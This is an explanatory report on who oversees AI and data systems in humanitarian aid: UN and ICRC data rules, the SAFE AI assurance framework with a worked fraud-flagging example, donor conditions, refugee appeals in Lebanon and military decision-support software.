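| UNHCR's data protection policies (2015 and 2022) | UNHCR's staff | UNHCR | Nobody outside UNHCR |
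| The ICRC's data protection rules (2015, since revised) | The ICRC's staff | The ICRC's data protection office, then its control commission | The commission, which the ICRC created |
| UN system privacy principles (2018) | No one directly; each UN body is meant to adopt its own rules | Nowhere | Nobody |
| Inter-agency guidance on data responsibility (2021, revised 2023) | No one | Nowhere | Nobody |

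UNHCR's 2015 policy gives refugees the right to see their data, to have it corrected and to object to its use. The data controller is normally UNHCR's representative in the country concerned, so a refugee who objects to something that office has done must first ask the same office to reconsider. A data protection officer at headquarters advises and monitors but does not run the country offices. The policy called for a full risk assessment before UNHCR agreed to share data about the Rohingya, but staff skipped it, with no published consequence. UNHCR's internal auditors are more independent than WFP's because they work for the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services, not the High Commissioner, although UNHCR funds their work.

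WFP has had its own guide to personal data since 2016, but auditors found in 2017 that staff were breaking WFP's rules. In its data strategy for 2024 to 2026, WFP "acknowledges the significance of data protection and security". The strategy helps managers set priorities, but people whose data WFP holds cannot use it to get their records changed.

In 2018, a committee of senior UN managers adopted principles on personal data for the UN system. They cover ten subjects, including purpose, accuracy, retention and transfers to others. UN bodies agreed on a similar set for the ethical use of AI in 2022. These texts have probably helped smaller agencies that had no policy at all, but the committee did not set up an office to receive complaints or check compliance. The UN's Joint Inspection Unit can examine any participating agency and could do this job well, but it can only recommend changes.

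The most practical of these documents is the guidance from the Inter-Agency Standing Committee, the forum in which UN bodies, the Red Cross and charities coordinate their emergency work. It asks the agencies in each country to agree on what data they will share, assess the risks together and keep a record of incidents, which a single agency's policy cannot achieve. But it is voluntary, and the agencies that would have to criticise a member for ignoring it also need that member's lorries and lists of aid recipients.

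Among aid agencies, the ICRC has gone furthest in overseeing itself. People unhappy with its data protection office can appeal to the Data Protection Independent Control Commission, which is separate from management and can rule on individual complaints. The ICRC accepts this check even though it has immunity much like a UN agency's. However, it wrote the commission's mandate and could change it. The commission also relies on people to come forward, and few families in a displacement camp will have heard of a commission in Geneva or know what data the ICRC holds about them.

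## Can donors and outside auditors take the regulator's place?

Nearly everyone who checks an aid agency's systems today either works for the agency or, like the ICRC's control commission, works under a mandate the agency wrote. Independent assurance would have outsiders check those systems against a set standard, with evidence that someone other than the operator can inspect. McElhinney and colleagues argue that aid should copy aviation and pharmaceuticals, which rely on such assurance. Regulators and third-party inspectors certify aircraft, and independent reviewers assess clinical trials before a drug goes on sale. People trust the result because the assessors are separate from the company whose product they assess.

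They argue that agencies would benefit too, because after a failure an agency would be asked whether it followed the standard instead of why it acted as it did. An agency facing a parliamentary inquiry would much prefer that question. But a family that wrongly lost its food still needs to know why, so a standard that mainly protected agencies from blame could leave the family worse off.

### What stands behind an aircraft inspector

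In March 2019, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, aviation authorities around the world grounded the plane. The American regulator did not let it carry passengers again until November 2020. Inspection had failed before the crashes, partly because the regulator had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Grounding the plane still worked because no airline may fly a model without a valid certificate.

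Drug regulation works in a similar way. The US regulator approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, in 2011 on condition that its maker ran another trial. The trial found no benefit, and the regulator withdrew its approval in 2023 despite years of resistance from the company.

Nobody needs a licence to score families in a refugee camp, so there is no licence to revoke. A drug company must hand over its trial data to sell a drug, but an aid agency can refuse to open its files, and a UN agency's immunity protects that refusal. Inspectors also cannot always rely on the state to enforce their orders, since in northern Yemen the Houthis would hold that power.

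Since 2015 the Humanitarian Quality Assurance Initiative, a body in Geneva, has carried out voluntary audits of aid organisations against the Core Humanitarian Standard, a general code of good practice. It can withdraw a certificate, but an organisation can keep working without one. An outside auditor of AI would have about the same power unless the law changed.

### Four stages and three tiers

The most detailed standard so far is SAFE AI, which the British Foreign Office funded. The CDAC Network, an alliance that works on communication with people in crises, developed it with the Alan Turing Institute and the consultancy Humanitarian AI Advisory. One of the standard's five authors has since joined the Foreign Office. *SAFE AI* version 1.1 (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, May 2026) divides a system's life into four stages: defining the problem, design, development, and deployment with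 monitoring. The project's web page (CDAC Network, *SAFE AI*) now offers version 1.2, from August, with the same stages and tiers.

Each stage ends at a decision gate, where the organisation must decide whether to continue, redesign or stop. At the first two gates, it carries out an impact assessment, a structured analysis of who could be harmed and how. It adds the results to a Transparency Card, a running record of the system's purpose, data, risks, tests, responsible staff and incidents. The organisation publishes the card before the system goes live. The team that builds a system must not approve its deployment.

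How much of this an organisation must do depends on the risk tier:

| Tier | Typical use | What the organisation does | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, baseline | Internal advice that staff can easily reverse | Short impact assessment, short Card | 1–2 days |
| 2, enhanced | AI influences who gets priority, but staff decide | Full assessment and Card, technical checks, some consultation with affected people | 1–2 weeks |
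| 3, high-risk | AI directly affects access to aid, protection or information | All of the above, mandatory design work with affected people, ongoing monitoring, probably outside specialists | Varies |

Organisations must formally reassess busy or public-facing systems in the upper two tiers at least every three months, and small internal ones every six months. The one to two weeks for Tier 2 looks optimistic, since the tier covers systems that influence which families get aid, and negotiating the contract terms alone could take longer.

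### A fraud-flagging model, from idea to shutdown

Suppose a charity sends monthly cash to 50,000 households, and a software company offers it a model that flags likely fraud. The figures in this example are invented.

At the first stage, the charity has to state its problem without mentioning AI. For example, it could write "We are losing money to false claims" but not "We should use machine learning on our payment data." The team then asks whether something simpler would work, such as random home visits or closer checks on the shops that pay out the cash. Since most aid fraud by value happens in procurement, it may find that a model run on payment data would miss most of the losses. Under SAFE AI, the team can legitimately decide not to use AI.

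Families gave the charity their phone numbers and household details to receive cash. Using that data to predict fraud is a new purpose, so if the charity goes ahead, it has to tell the families and let them object without losing aid.

It also has to check six conditions for refusing to deploy. The charity should pause, redesign or stop if any of these is true and it cannot fix the problem:

- People have no real way to challenge a decision.
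- Nobody clearly answers for the system.
- The system reuses data in ways people would not expect.
- It weighs heavily on people who cannot opt out.
- It replaces essential human judgement.
- The main reason for adopting it is urgency, cost or a donor's expectations.

Taken literally, the fourth condition would rule this model out, because a family that needs the cash cannot leave the programme. The model is therefore acceptable only if the charity can reduce the harm enough, and the charity makes that judgement itself.

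A model belongs in Tier 2 if payments continue while staff investigate a flag, and in Tier 3 if a flag freezes the payment. When in doubt, the charity must choose the higher tier.

At the design stage, the team estimates the cost of errors. Say 1% of households (500) are claiming fraudulently, and the model catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 3% of honest households. The share of flagged households that are really committing fraud is

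$$\frac{0.8 \times 500}{0.8 \times 500 + 0.03 \times 49{,}500} = \frac{400}{1{,}885} \approx 21\%$$

Although the model sounds accurate, almost four in five of the families it flags are honest. The charity would therefore need a red line, something the system must never do. McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) say in *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* that aid workers and affected people should draw these lines together. Here, the line could be that no payment stops until a person has checked the case. At 45 minutes a case, checking all 1,885 flags would take one employee about 35 weeks. If the charity later laid off that employee and let the software freeze payments by itself, the model would move up to Tier 3 and the charity would have to assess it again.

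The third stage includes the contract, and the charity has most leverage before it signs. Among the minimum terms are:

- a plain statement of what the system does and whom it affects
- clear ownership of the data and of any improvements the supplier makes with it
- liability for errors that harm recipients
- notice of any significant change to the model, with new documentation
- the right for the charity or a qualified third party to audit the system, including its logs and the origin of its training data, during the contract and for a set period afterwards
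- on exit, the return of all data in usable formats, with the system's documentation
- penalties for serious breaches

If a supplier refuses these terms, the charity should not sign. If the supplier accepts, the charity tests the model with recipients taking part and records its performance as a baseline for later checks. A body outside the project team signs off, and the Card names one person with the authority to pause the system.

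At the start of the fourth stage, before the model goes live, the charity publishes the Card and tells families, through channels they already use, what the model does and how to challenge it. Suppose that five months later the supplier updates the software and the share of honest households it flags rises from 3% to 5%, or from 1,485 to 2,475 families. Only about one flag in seven is now correct. The contract required the supplier to announce the update and allowed the charity to delay it. Without those clauses, staff would notice only a longer queue. The charity can then continue using the model, adjust its procedures, make the supplier fix the problem, pause the model or shut it down, and it must record its reasons. If it shuts the model down, it has to tell families and account for the data.

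An outside auditor could help a good deal by checking both the staff's reviews and the model's flags. Staff who review the flags properly should clear almost four in five of them. If the logs show that they clear one in ten, they are probably approving whatever the software says. The auditor could also re-investigate 300 randomly chosen flagged cases to estimate the share of flagged families who are honest, to within about five percentage points. Checking how much fraud the model misses is much harder, because a random sample of 300 unflagged households would contain, on average, fewer than one fraudulent claim. A small audit can therefore measure the harm to honest families, but it would struggle to confirm the savings that persuaded the charity to buy the model.

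An audit measures error rates, so even a good one would not restore a particular family's cash. If the reviewer got a family's case wrong, the family would still have to complain to the charity.

### Software that nobody chose

The decision gates work only if someone decides to adopt a system, but systems often arrive without such a decision. *Reinventing humanitarian aid procurement for the age of AI* (Coppi, 2026) draws on 70 interviews in and around the aid sector and finds that algorithms mostly reach aid organisations through updates and add-ons to products they already use. Their purchasing rules are for comparing prices of a fixed product and do not cover one that changes every month.

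CDAC Network's *Governance, procurement and the frontline* describes a panel where Coppi gave the example of a helpline chatbot that followed fixed rules until a routine supplier update turned it into an AI system. The organisation had to shut the service down. Richer governments have the same problem. Tech Policy Press' *Uncovering the Humanitarian and Nonprofit Sectors' AI Governance Crisis* describes chatbots that Ireland's justice department used, including one that informed asylum seekers about legal procedures. Critics said the department had brought them in through an existing technology contract, and independent tests found that they could give misleading legal information.

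The SAFE AI checklist covers whether an organisation has an inventory of its AI, including features inside other software. Coppi goes further and advises aid groups to assume that any proprietary system they cannot audit may contain algorithms. The panel also suggested that suppliers should leave AI features off until the customer chooses them. But staff can enforce such terms only if they can read them, and even the teams responsible for governing the software often cannot access the contracts.

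A charity of 40 people on a free software licence has no chance of getting a large technology company to accept an audit clause. Even WFP, with far more bargaining power, went years without a clear plan for leaving Palantir. McElhinney and colleagues suggest that organisations put joint pressure on suppliers. Coppi thinks it is safest for organisations to lead development themselves, using open-source software, but concedes that most cannot afford to for now. Shared services may be more realistic. The UN's computing centre now hosts AI tools for UN agencies and offers them a protected space for testing, and donors could fund something similar for local groups.

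### No duty and no certificate

SAFE AI states in its disclaimer that it "does not create binding obligations, confer certification status" or replace an organisation's own controls. It calls design work with affected people "mandatory" in Tier 3, but this means only that an organisation must do that work to follow the framework, and no one can make an organisation follow it.

They also say that SAFE AI differs from self-assessment because an outside group wrote the standard and organisations must keep evidence in a form that others can inspect. This improves on internal policies, which each agency writes and interprets for itself. But they acknowledge that in the current phase organisations still monitor themselves and approve their own deployments. They plan an independent audit body for a second phase, with shared costs and free access for organisations in the Global South. The August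 web page still describes independent assurance as the next step.

There is little public sign that organisations have adopted the framework. McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, in *SAFE AI Framework*, invite organisations to adopt it, but neither that page nor the project's main page names one that has. According to CDAC Network's *Community of Practice*, members of its discussion group test the tools and give feedback. The project consulted staff of WFP, the Red Cross and the International Rescue Committee, among many other experts, but their advice does not commit their employers to using the framework. The framework came out only in May 2026, and large agencies rarely change their procedures within months. Published Transparency Cards would be the clearest evidence of use.

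Competition for money may be slowing this down. ReliefWeb's *FCDO SAFE AI Roundtable*, a summary of a March 2025 Foreign Office meeting, reports that competition for shrinking funds limits what aid organisations share about AI. A charity that published the 21% figure from the example could lose a grant to one that published nothing. Donors could remove that disadvantage by requiring every applicant to publish a Card.

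### What donors can demand

A donor can attach conditions to a grant and stop paying if the recipient ignores them. This works even with a UN agency, because immunity from lawsuits does not entitle it to next year's money. SAFE AI lists what a donor should ask for at five points:

| Point in the grant | What the donor asks for |
|---|---|
| Proposal | A plain description of the AI use, its risk tier, how the organisation will involve people and get consent, and proof that it can manage the system |
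| Design | A completed impact assessment with concrete safeguards |
| Procurement | The Transparency Card, audit rights in the supplier contract and a clear statement of who answers for decisions |
| Deployment | Evidence that staff do overrule the system and that complaints lead to action |
| Monitoring | Signs of harm, such as complaints that never reach the designers; if necessary, the donor makes a fix or a shutdown a condition of further money |

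Donors should base their demands on a project's risk, not the size of its grant. A $50,000 chatbot that tells refugees how to claim asylum needs more scrutiny than a multimillion-dollar system for managing warehouses.

Donors have used this kind of leverage before. In February 2018, after reports that Oxfam staff in Haiti had paid for sex, Oxfam agreed to stop bidding for British government money until it met higher standards. The government then tightened the safeguarding rules for all the charities it funded. But this followed a public scandal, and an error in a scoring formula used in a camp is much less likely to cause one. Britain also had a charity regulator, which investigated Oxfam and issued an official warning.

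Donors have limited power to inspect the work they fund. Most UN agencies follow a "single audit principle", which reserves audits for their own internal and external auditors, so donors generally have to rely on those auditors' reports. The European Commission, however, has negotiated the right to send its own verification missions. Donors also need staff who can tell whether a safeguard works or merely exists on paper, and they have been losing such staff. The United States, long the largest donor, closed its aid agency in July 2025.

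Withholding money can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. In June 2023, when about 20 million people in Ethiopia needed food, the United States and WFP halted food aid across the country after discovering widespread theft. General distributions restarted only late in the year. A donor can use smaller penalties for a faulty algorithm, such as refusing to pay for the software while continuing to pay for the food. It should write these penalties into the grant at the start, because a decent donor will hesitate to carry out a threat to cut off a whole programme.

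### Money that carries no conditions

Much aid passes through several organisations before it reaches people in need. In a pooled fund, several governments pay into one account, and a manager, usually the UN's humanitarian coordination office, OCHA, makes grants from it. In pass-through funding, a donor pays a large agency, which pays a charity, which may pay a local group. The donor has a contract only with the first organisation, and the donor's conditions reach the last one only if every organisation in between copies them into its own agreements. McElhinney and colleagues report that pooled and pass-through funds currently carry no conditions on AI, although they are the channels closest to affected people.

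These channels are growing in importance. In May 2026, allAfrica's *Who Should Run Pooled Funds?* reported that the United States was putting another $1.8 billion through UN pooled funds, on top of an earlier $2 billion, and that aid groups would have 12 months to spend it. A group that must hire staff, find families and hand out cash within a year has little time to negotiate audit clauses.

The concentration of money could also make the gap easier to close. OCHA could add one clause to its standard grant agreement and reach many organisations at once, including local ones that no foreign ministry deals with directly. But few local organisations in Parkinson's survey had an AI policy, so requiring full Tier 3 paperwork would push many of them out and send the money back to the large agencies. To avoid this, the fund would have to pay for the checks it required or provide a shared auditor.

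A clause has no effect where a donor gives nothing. The initial list of countries for the first $2 billion left out Afghanistan and Yemen because American officials feared that the Taliban and the Houthis would divert the money. That concern is reasonable, but the exclusion leaves one of the largest donors with no leverage over systems in two of the places where people have the fewest alternatives.

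### Donors are not neutral

Donors want proof that their money reached real people, which often means collecting more data about them. UNHCR cited donors' confidence when it defended compulsory fingerprinting of Rohingya refugees. A donor that insists on biometric proof of delivery has a conflict of interest when it judges whether an agency collects too much data.

Counter-terrorism rules add to the pressure. The United States has long made aid groups in some places, including the West Bank and Gaza, submit the names of partner organisations' senior staff for vetting. Some donors have also wanted charities to check recipients against sanctions lists, using software that allows for different spellings of names. Suppose five of the 50,000 households in the cash programme include someone on a list, and the software finds all five but also wrongly matches 0.5% of the rest. It would produce about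 250 false matches, and only about 2% of its alerts would be right. Under SAFE AI this would surely be a Tier 3 system, because it can cause a family to lose its aid, but the donor that should ask for the impact assessment is also the one demanding the screening.

Donors have relaxed some of these rules under pressure. In December 2022, the UN Security Council exempted most humanitarian aid from its asset freezes. In February 2023, France's highest administrative court annulled government guidelines on screening the final recipients of development aid after charities challenged them. Access to a functioning court helped the charities win this change.

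The budget conflict may be the hardest to avoid. At the March 2025 meeting, the Foreign Office's humanitarian director said that the aid system could help only 100 million of the 300 million people who needed it, and that AI had a significant role in identifying and supporting them. Weeks earlier, Britain had announced that it would cut its aid budget from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027. Participants at the same meeting heard that nobody was investing enough in assurance. *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence*, published by the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative, describes the risk that agencies short of money will put lower costs and faster reporting ahead of people's ability to challenge or refuse AI.

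SAFE AI therefore depends on donors to enforce a standard under which donor expectations can be a reason to refuse a system. Britain deserves credit for funding a framework that includes that condition. Donors could reduce this conflict of interest by funding the audit body several years in advance through a common pool, so that none of them could cut its budget after an unwelcome report. They could also apply the impact assessment they ask of charities to their own demands for data and screening, and publish the result.

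## What can affected people, local groups and the press enforce?

SAFE AI advises donors to ask for evidence that complaints lead to action. UNHCR and WFP have published enough figures about their cash aid for Syrian refugees in Lebanon to show roughly how often that happens.

### One appeal in Lebanon

In the autumn of 2018, a Syrian couple with three children could lose their monthly cash because the agencies' formula no longer ranked them among the poorest. A text message would tell them that they were not eligible, but not why. *Accountability to Affected Populations (AAP)* (Smith, 2019) examined WFP's cash programme a few months later and found that none of the refugees in the focus groups knew why the agencies had included, kept or dropped them. The agencies feared that people who knew the criteria might cheat or have more children to qualify.

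The couple call the hotline, which a commercial firm runs for UNHCR. The charge starts as soon as the line connects, so even a short wait uses up credit. Refugees remembered waiting two or three minutes to speak to someone, while the call centre's records showed 22 to 47 seconds. The operator follows a script and can log a complaint but cannot change the decision. Some callers were told that other families were "more vulnerable", although their neighbours looked just as poor. Others were told that somebody would study their file, and then heard nothing more. In a survey that Smith cites, 67% of those who had called about selection considered the matter unresolved.

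Getting through to the hotline then became harder. O'Callaghan, Trembley and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the UNHCR/WFP Joint Action for Multipurpose Cash Assistance in Lebanon*, report that monthly calls rose from about 46,000 in 2017 to 133,000 in 2021, while the share that operators answered fell from about 90% to 52%. UNHCR and WFP split the hotline in two in late 2021, which seems to have helped. In *Joint Cash Assistance Operation for Basic Needs*, they report answering 1.4 million calls in 2023. That is about 117,000 a month, compared with roughly 69,000 a month in 2021.

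The couple can also appeal, through a formal process the agencies introduced in 2018. UNHCR's *Outcome Monitoring Report* gives the clearest figures. Refugees lodged 67,500 claims in September and October 2018, and UNHCR added 2,740 families to its cash programme from January 2019, or about one for every 25 claims. The success rate per family may have been somewhat higher, because some families may have claimed twice and WFP may have accepted others into its own programme.

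To get in on appeal, a family had to be receiving no other cash or food aid, or have just lost such aid. It also had to fit a profile that the formula often missed, such as a household with an elderly person at risk, and the formula had to have already classed it as severely vulnerable. The appeal could therefore help a family that the formula ranked as very poor but the budget did not reach, but not one that the formula had wrongly ranked as better off, unless UNHCR first corrected the record behind the score.

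Women headed 36% of the families admitted on appeal, compared with 26% of those the formula chose, and 56% of the appeal families had nobody in work, compared with 36%. The appeal families also spent more per person, $115 a month against $82, partly because they were much smaller and every family received the same $175 for non-food needs. Whether they were needier depends on whether need means low spending or being unable to earn.

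In 2023, 13,500 families, 5% of all those assisted, got assistance through the appeal, but the agencies did not say how many had appealed. That December they cut the number of families they helped by 30%. Under UNHCR's *WhatsApp GRM announcement* (2023), a family left out had six weeks to submit one claim, online, by phone or through staff. UNHCR and WFP decided the claims themselves. WFP warned in *Targeting and Access to Assistance* (2023) that only a limited number of families would get assistance again.

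### Appeals when the money runs out

In April 2025 the agencies suspended the refugees' appeals process because they were short of funds. WFP explained in September that callers could still receive counselling, but nobody would reconsider their cases. Refugees still could not appeal in the summer of 2026.

The agencies had practical difficulties with appeals. Families who appealed in September and October 2018 got their first cash in January 2019. At that speed, the three-month cycle of 2026 would have been nearly over before any appeal succeeded. Reserving places for appeals also means helping fewer families at the start.

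But WFP kept an appeals process for Lebanese citizens during the same funding crisis. In 2025 it assessed 25,000 Lebanese households, bringing the total since 2024 to 97,100. It chose 21,100 of that total for food parcels, then added about 2,600 on appeal, roughly 3% of those it had turned down. Reserving places for appeals also does less harm than it seems to, because the families who would otherwise take them are the last ones above the cut-off, and their scores barely differ from those of the families just below it. The agency can correct a wrong record without using any places, by fixing it now and using it in the next cycle.

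Another exercise in 2025 shows that a decision is much easier to reverse when it rests on a simple fact, because the family knows what it has to prove, unlike a family that disputes its score. Hundreds of thousands of Syrians had gone home after the change of government in Syria, so UNHCR began checking who still lived in Lebanon. The agencies suspended cash for 42,000 households from June until they could confirm their presence, and by mid-September they had reinstated about 20,000. Many of the rest had presumably left. Families that proved they were still in Lebanon got their cash back, although some may have gone without it for months.

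### CAMEALEON

For several years, an outside monitor also checked WFP's cash aid to refugees in Lebanon. The Cash Monitoring, Evaluation, Accountability and Learning Organizational Network (CAMEALEON) began work in December 2017. Three charities ran it: the Norwegian Refugee Council, Oxfam and Solidarités International. The EU and Britain wanted separate organisations to deliver the cash and to check it, and they made WFP's acceptance of a monitor a condition of its contract. They funded CAMEALEON with Germany and Norway.

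CAMEALEON's mandate was to monitor WFP's multi-purpose cash, which initially went to about 23,000 families. It did not cover UNHCR's nearly identical programme, although the two agencies shared the formula, the bank card and much of the data. WFP could not change the shared system alone, so CAMEALEON made few formal recommendations about how the formula determined who received cash.

CAMEALEON also depended on WFP, the organisation it was checking. By CAMEALEON's own description, a steering committee of WFP and its donors governed the work. An outside evaluation published by CAMEALEON (2022) found that WFP could negotiate over CAMEALEON's findings and that they needed WFP's approval. This slowed publication, and a study of cash machines carried out in 2020 did not appear until 2021. CAMEALEON received the questionnaire and reports from WFP's food security survey but not the data. It obtained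 the programme's budget only after long negotiations with WFP's headquarters in Rome. The budget allowed it to calculate for the first time what share of the money was reaching refugees, and EU officials then began asking for such figures routinely.

By 2022 CAMEALEON had made 49 recommendations. WFP accepted 29, partly accepted 10 and rejected 8, and two had no recorded answer. Nobody systematically checked whether WFP carried out the ones it accepted. The donors thought CAMEALEON would have a conflict of interest if it did this, so they gave the job to the steering committee, whose members had little time for it. They decided in 2018 to appoint a coordinator, who started in September 2021.

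| Problem | What changed | What refugees still reported in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Many could not use a cash machine | Demonstrations and a training video | Men at some machines demanded 100,000 Lebanese pounds to let people withdraw |
| Several trips a month to collect aid | UN agencies paid on the same day | Machines and card offices were far away and expensive to reach |
| Unclear why some families got aid | No clear change | They did not know the criteria |

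WFP objected that groups of 15 to 20 people could not represent a caseload of 1.3 million. The objection is fair if the groups are used to estimate how common a problem is, but a small group can still reveal that extortion happens. The evaluation also has weaknesses, because CAMEALEON suggested most of the interviewees and WFP allowed one group discussion with five staff instead of the seven interviews the evaluators wanted.

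The evaluators suggested that CAMEALEON could become a general research hub, but warned that it would then have to give up its role as WFP's monitor. It seems to have made that change. *Transparency and Accountability from the Bottom-Up* (Rodgers and Saghir, 2025), a CAMEALEON paper co-funded by the EU and Norway, describes CAMEALEON as a research and learning network covering social assistance in Lebanon. Rodgers and Saghir found that people were still being refused by text message without a reason. "They tell us to call the hotline, but it's cold as ice," one Lebanese man said. In eight of twelve focus groups, people thought selection was largely luck.

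### Does consultation change the system?

WFP found refugee advisory groups useful for learning how people might interpret its messages. But no one in Smith's focus groups remembered being consulted about the cash programme, even when WFP switched some families from cash to vouchers that none of them preferred. UNHCR had stopped using refugee volunteers to collect opinions because it feared for their safety.

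Consultation did influence one important choice. Refugees had told the agencies' partners that they preferred smaller payments to more families, and O'Callaghan and colleagues found that this was part of the reason the agencies spread the money more widely. In the researchers' own survey of 1,000 people, 41% preferred that option and 18% wanted larger payments for fewer families. Support for spreading the money was 65% among people who had lost their aid and 39% among those still receiving it, so the result of a consultation depends partly on whom an agency asks. The agencies did not ask refugees to choose the formula's traits or weights.

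The clearest examples of consultation on an algorithm come from richer places. In Pittsburgh, a charity that delivers surplus food worked with researchers led by Min Kyung Lee on a system to decide where each donation should go. Staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations each helped to build a model of their own priorities. The system chose recipients by combining the models' votes, so the participants' choices determined its design. In results published in 2019, it distributed food more fairly than the staff had.

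In 2023, Amsterdam piloted a model for flagging possible welfare fraud, even though a council of benefit recipients and their advocates opposed it. The city then abandoned the model because the pilot showed that it was biased and did no better than caseworkers. The council had been right, but its opposition had not been enough to stop the pilot.

An aid agency could avoid Amsterdam's mistake by stating before it consults which decisions are still open and who can veto them. It should also consult people it has excluded from aid, because a panel of current recipients is likely to defend the existing list.

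### What exposure achieves

Outsiders and insiders who took risks exposed many of the worst failures. Human Rights Watch interviewed Rohingya whose data went to Myanmar, a whistleblower described the warnings before the Gaza breach, and journalists obtained the audit of WFP's Palantir partnership. They established facts the agencies had not volunteered. But UNHCR denied wrongdoing, and WFP reopened its Gaza app while questions remained and very likely renewed the Palantir contract.

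Publicity achieved more when a court or parliament could act on it. In the Netherlands, journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws investigated the childcare-benefit scandal alongside two persistent members of parliament, and parliament could summon ministers and vote on compensation.

The UN has no parliament to hold it to account. In October 2010, days into Haiti's cholera outbreak, the Associated Press reporter Jonathan Katz visited the UN base there and saw waste leaking from it. The UN avoided admitting a role until August 2016, when the *New York Times* reported on a confidential draft in which Philip Alston, a UN human rights expert, strongly criticised its position. The press helped to win an apology but could not make anyone pay the victims.

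Whistleblowers can also pass evidence to a state that has the power to act. In 2014 Anders Kompass, a senior UN human rights official, gave French authorities a confidential report in which children in the Central African Republic described sexual abuse by French soldiers. France opened an investigation, though its judges later closed the case without a trial. The UN suspended Kompass, but its employment tribunal ordered it to lift the suspension and an internal investigation cleared him. Kompass could go to the tribunal because he was a UN employee, but a refugee who loses aid after complaining has no equivalent body to appeal to.

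### Lawyers, elders and religious courts

Local lawyers can take a government to court, as they did for Kenyans stuck in the refugee database, but officials may not obey the ruling even if the lawyers win. In 2018 Lebanon's highest administrative court annulled the security agency's residence rules for Syrians, yet by most accounts the agency kept applying them. A court that cannot make its own government comply would be even less effective against a UN agency with immunity.

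Religious courts can sometimes correct the facts that a system relies on. Rodgers and Saghir quote a separated Lebanese woman whose aid went to her husband because the database still listed him as head of the household. Lebanon leaves marriage, divorce and custody to religious courts, so a ruling from one could help a woman prove that she now runs a separate household. The ruling would not oblige an aid agency to accept her as a new case, and these courts often favour husbands.

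Customary justice works through local relationships. In Somalia, clan elders settle many disputes under *xeer*, a customary law that relies heavily on compensation. A Somali charity that needs the elders' goodwill might put a family back on its aid list at their request, but elders have much less influence over a selection formula designed abroad. Women and members of minority clans have little say in *xeer*, and they may be the people a list has missed.

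A local intermediary may also be part of the problem. Some refugees told Smith that shopkeepers and community leaders in Lebanon's informal settlements kept the cash cards of families who owed money. An agency that collected complaints through these leaders would expose the families to the people they were complaining about.

National groups have had more success in changing rules. Lebanese organisations of people with disabilities, with help from UN agencies, campaigned for a national disability allowance, and the government introduced one in 2023 with EU money. It is open to Syrians, Palestinians and migrants as well as Lebanese. The groups could press a ministry that had the power to adopt the scheme. The groups also usefully spread accurate information. Three Syrians in Rodgers and Saghir's research had not applied because someone had wrongly told them their nationality excluded them.

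### Complaining under armed groups

All of this assumes that people can complain safely. In northern Yemen, where the Houthis have detained dozens of aid workers, an aid recipient who reports that an official stole a ration takes an obvious risk. A Houthi court sentenced four Yemeni journalists to death in 2020, and they were freed only in a prisoner exchange three years later. Complaining can also be dangerous where the state is in control. Mohib Ullah, the best-known Rohingya leader in Bangladesh's camps, was shot dead in his office in September 2021, and police blamed a Rohingya armed group.

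A complaints system can add to the danger because it records who accused whom. If an armed group seizes the agency's office, those records may be more harmful than the food list. A trusted local organisation can reduce this risk by reporting a pattern without names, for example that ten widows in one district lost their aid after the same update. The agency can then look for a fault in the data, but somebody will eventually have to know who each widow is to restore her food.

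### The least that a remedy requires

People need notice of the decision, preferably before the aid stops and in a language they can read. Advance notice alone did little to help Lebanese families who lost their food parcels, so its main use is to give people time to challenge the decision. In 2026 the World Food Programme (WFP) announced the results for refugees more than halfway through the first month of aid.

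Affected people also need a reason they can check. "We have recorded that two adults in your household work" lets a widow answer that her husband is dead, while "Other families are more vulnerable" gives her nothing to dispute. Giving such a reason would take one more text message, and Smith expected clearer information to reduce the number of calls considerably.

Somebody must then be able to change the decision, which a hotline operator with a script cannot do. The reviewer needs access to the record, the authority to overrule the score, and places or money in reserve, and should not be the person who made the original decision.

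Finally, people who complain need protection from retaliation. The agency should promise that a complaint will never reduce anyone's aid, store complaints separately from the aid register, and delete names once a case is closed. In places like northern Yemen, the agency may be unable to protect people from the authorities, and it should tell them so before asking for their names.

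## Who oversees the AI that armed forces and armed groups use?

An army cannot tell people that they are on its target list, so they cannot ask why or appeal. Someone inside the army has to check the list before a strike, or someone has to investigate afterwards, when the person may be dead. Civilian AI law rarely helps. The EU AI Act excludes purely military systems, and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI leaves out national defence. Governments insisted on these exclusions because they regard defence as their own business, and few would let a civilian regulator read intelligence files.

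### The rules that do apply

The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) explains that the law of armed conflict covers every means of fighting, including AI. Attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters. They must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect, and they must take precautions, such as checking that a target is what they think it is. In a submission to the UN, the ICRC stressed that the people who use a system must comply with the law and answer for their judgements, whatever technical tasks the machine performs.

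States are also supposed to check new weapons before using them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty with more than 170 parties, requires each party to determine whether a new weapon or method of warfare would break international law. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the results, and only a small minority are known to conduct reviews regularly. Israel, Turkey and the United States have not joined the treaty, although the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. It is also unclear whether software that only recommends targets counts as a weapon. The ICRC (2024) wants reviews to include such software when it is part of how an army expects to use a weapon.

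Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable if they knew, or should have known, that their forces were committing war crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. But someone under their command must have committed a crime, and most war crimes require intent or knowledge. If an analyst honestly believed an AI system's wrong recommendation, there may be no crime for which the commander is liable.

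The law of armed conflict and command responsibility bind armed groups too, but the Article 36 duty to review new weapons applies only to states. A group that fits a commercial drone with free image-recognition software has no legal office to review the weapon. Armed groups may also capture technology, as the Taliban did with American biometric devices.

### How software shapes a decision that a person approves

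A decision-support system is software that analyses large amounts of data to help people make military decisions, such as whom to attack. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. According to SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, a false identification by an autonomous weapon can kill immediately, while one by a decision-support system does harm only if a person acts on it.

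The officer who reviews the software's recommendations may not be much of a safeguard. The software determines which names reach the officer, in what order and with what evidence. The officer can reject a name but may never see the information that the software left out. The ICRC warns that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, may lead users to "rubber-stamp" recommendations, especially under time pressure. An enemy can also feed the system false data. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025), Dorsey and Bo similarly dispute the idea that these tools assist human decisions without influencing them.

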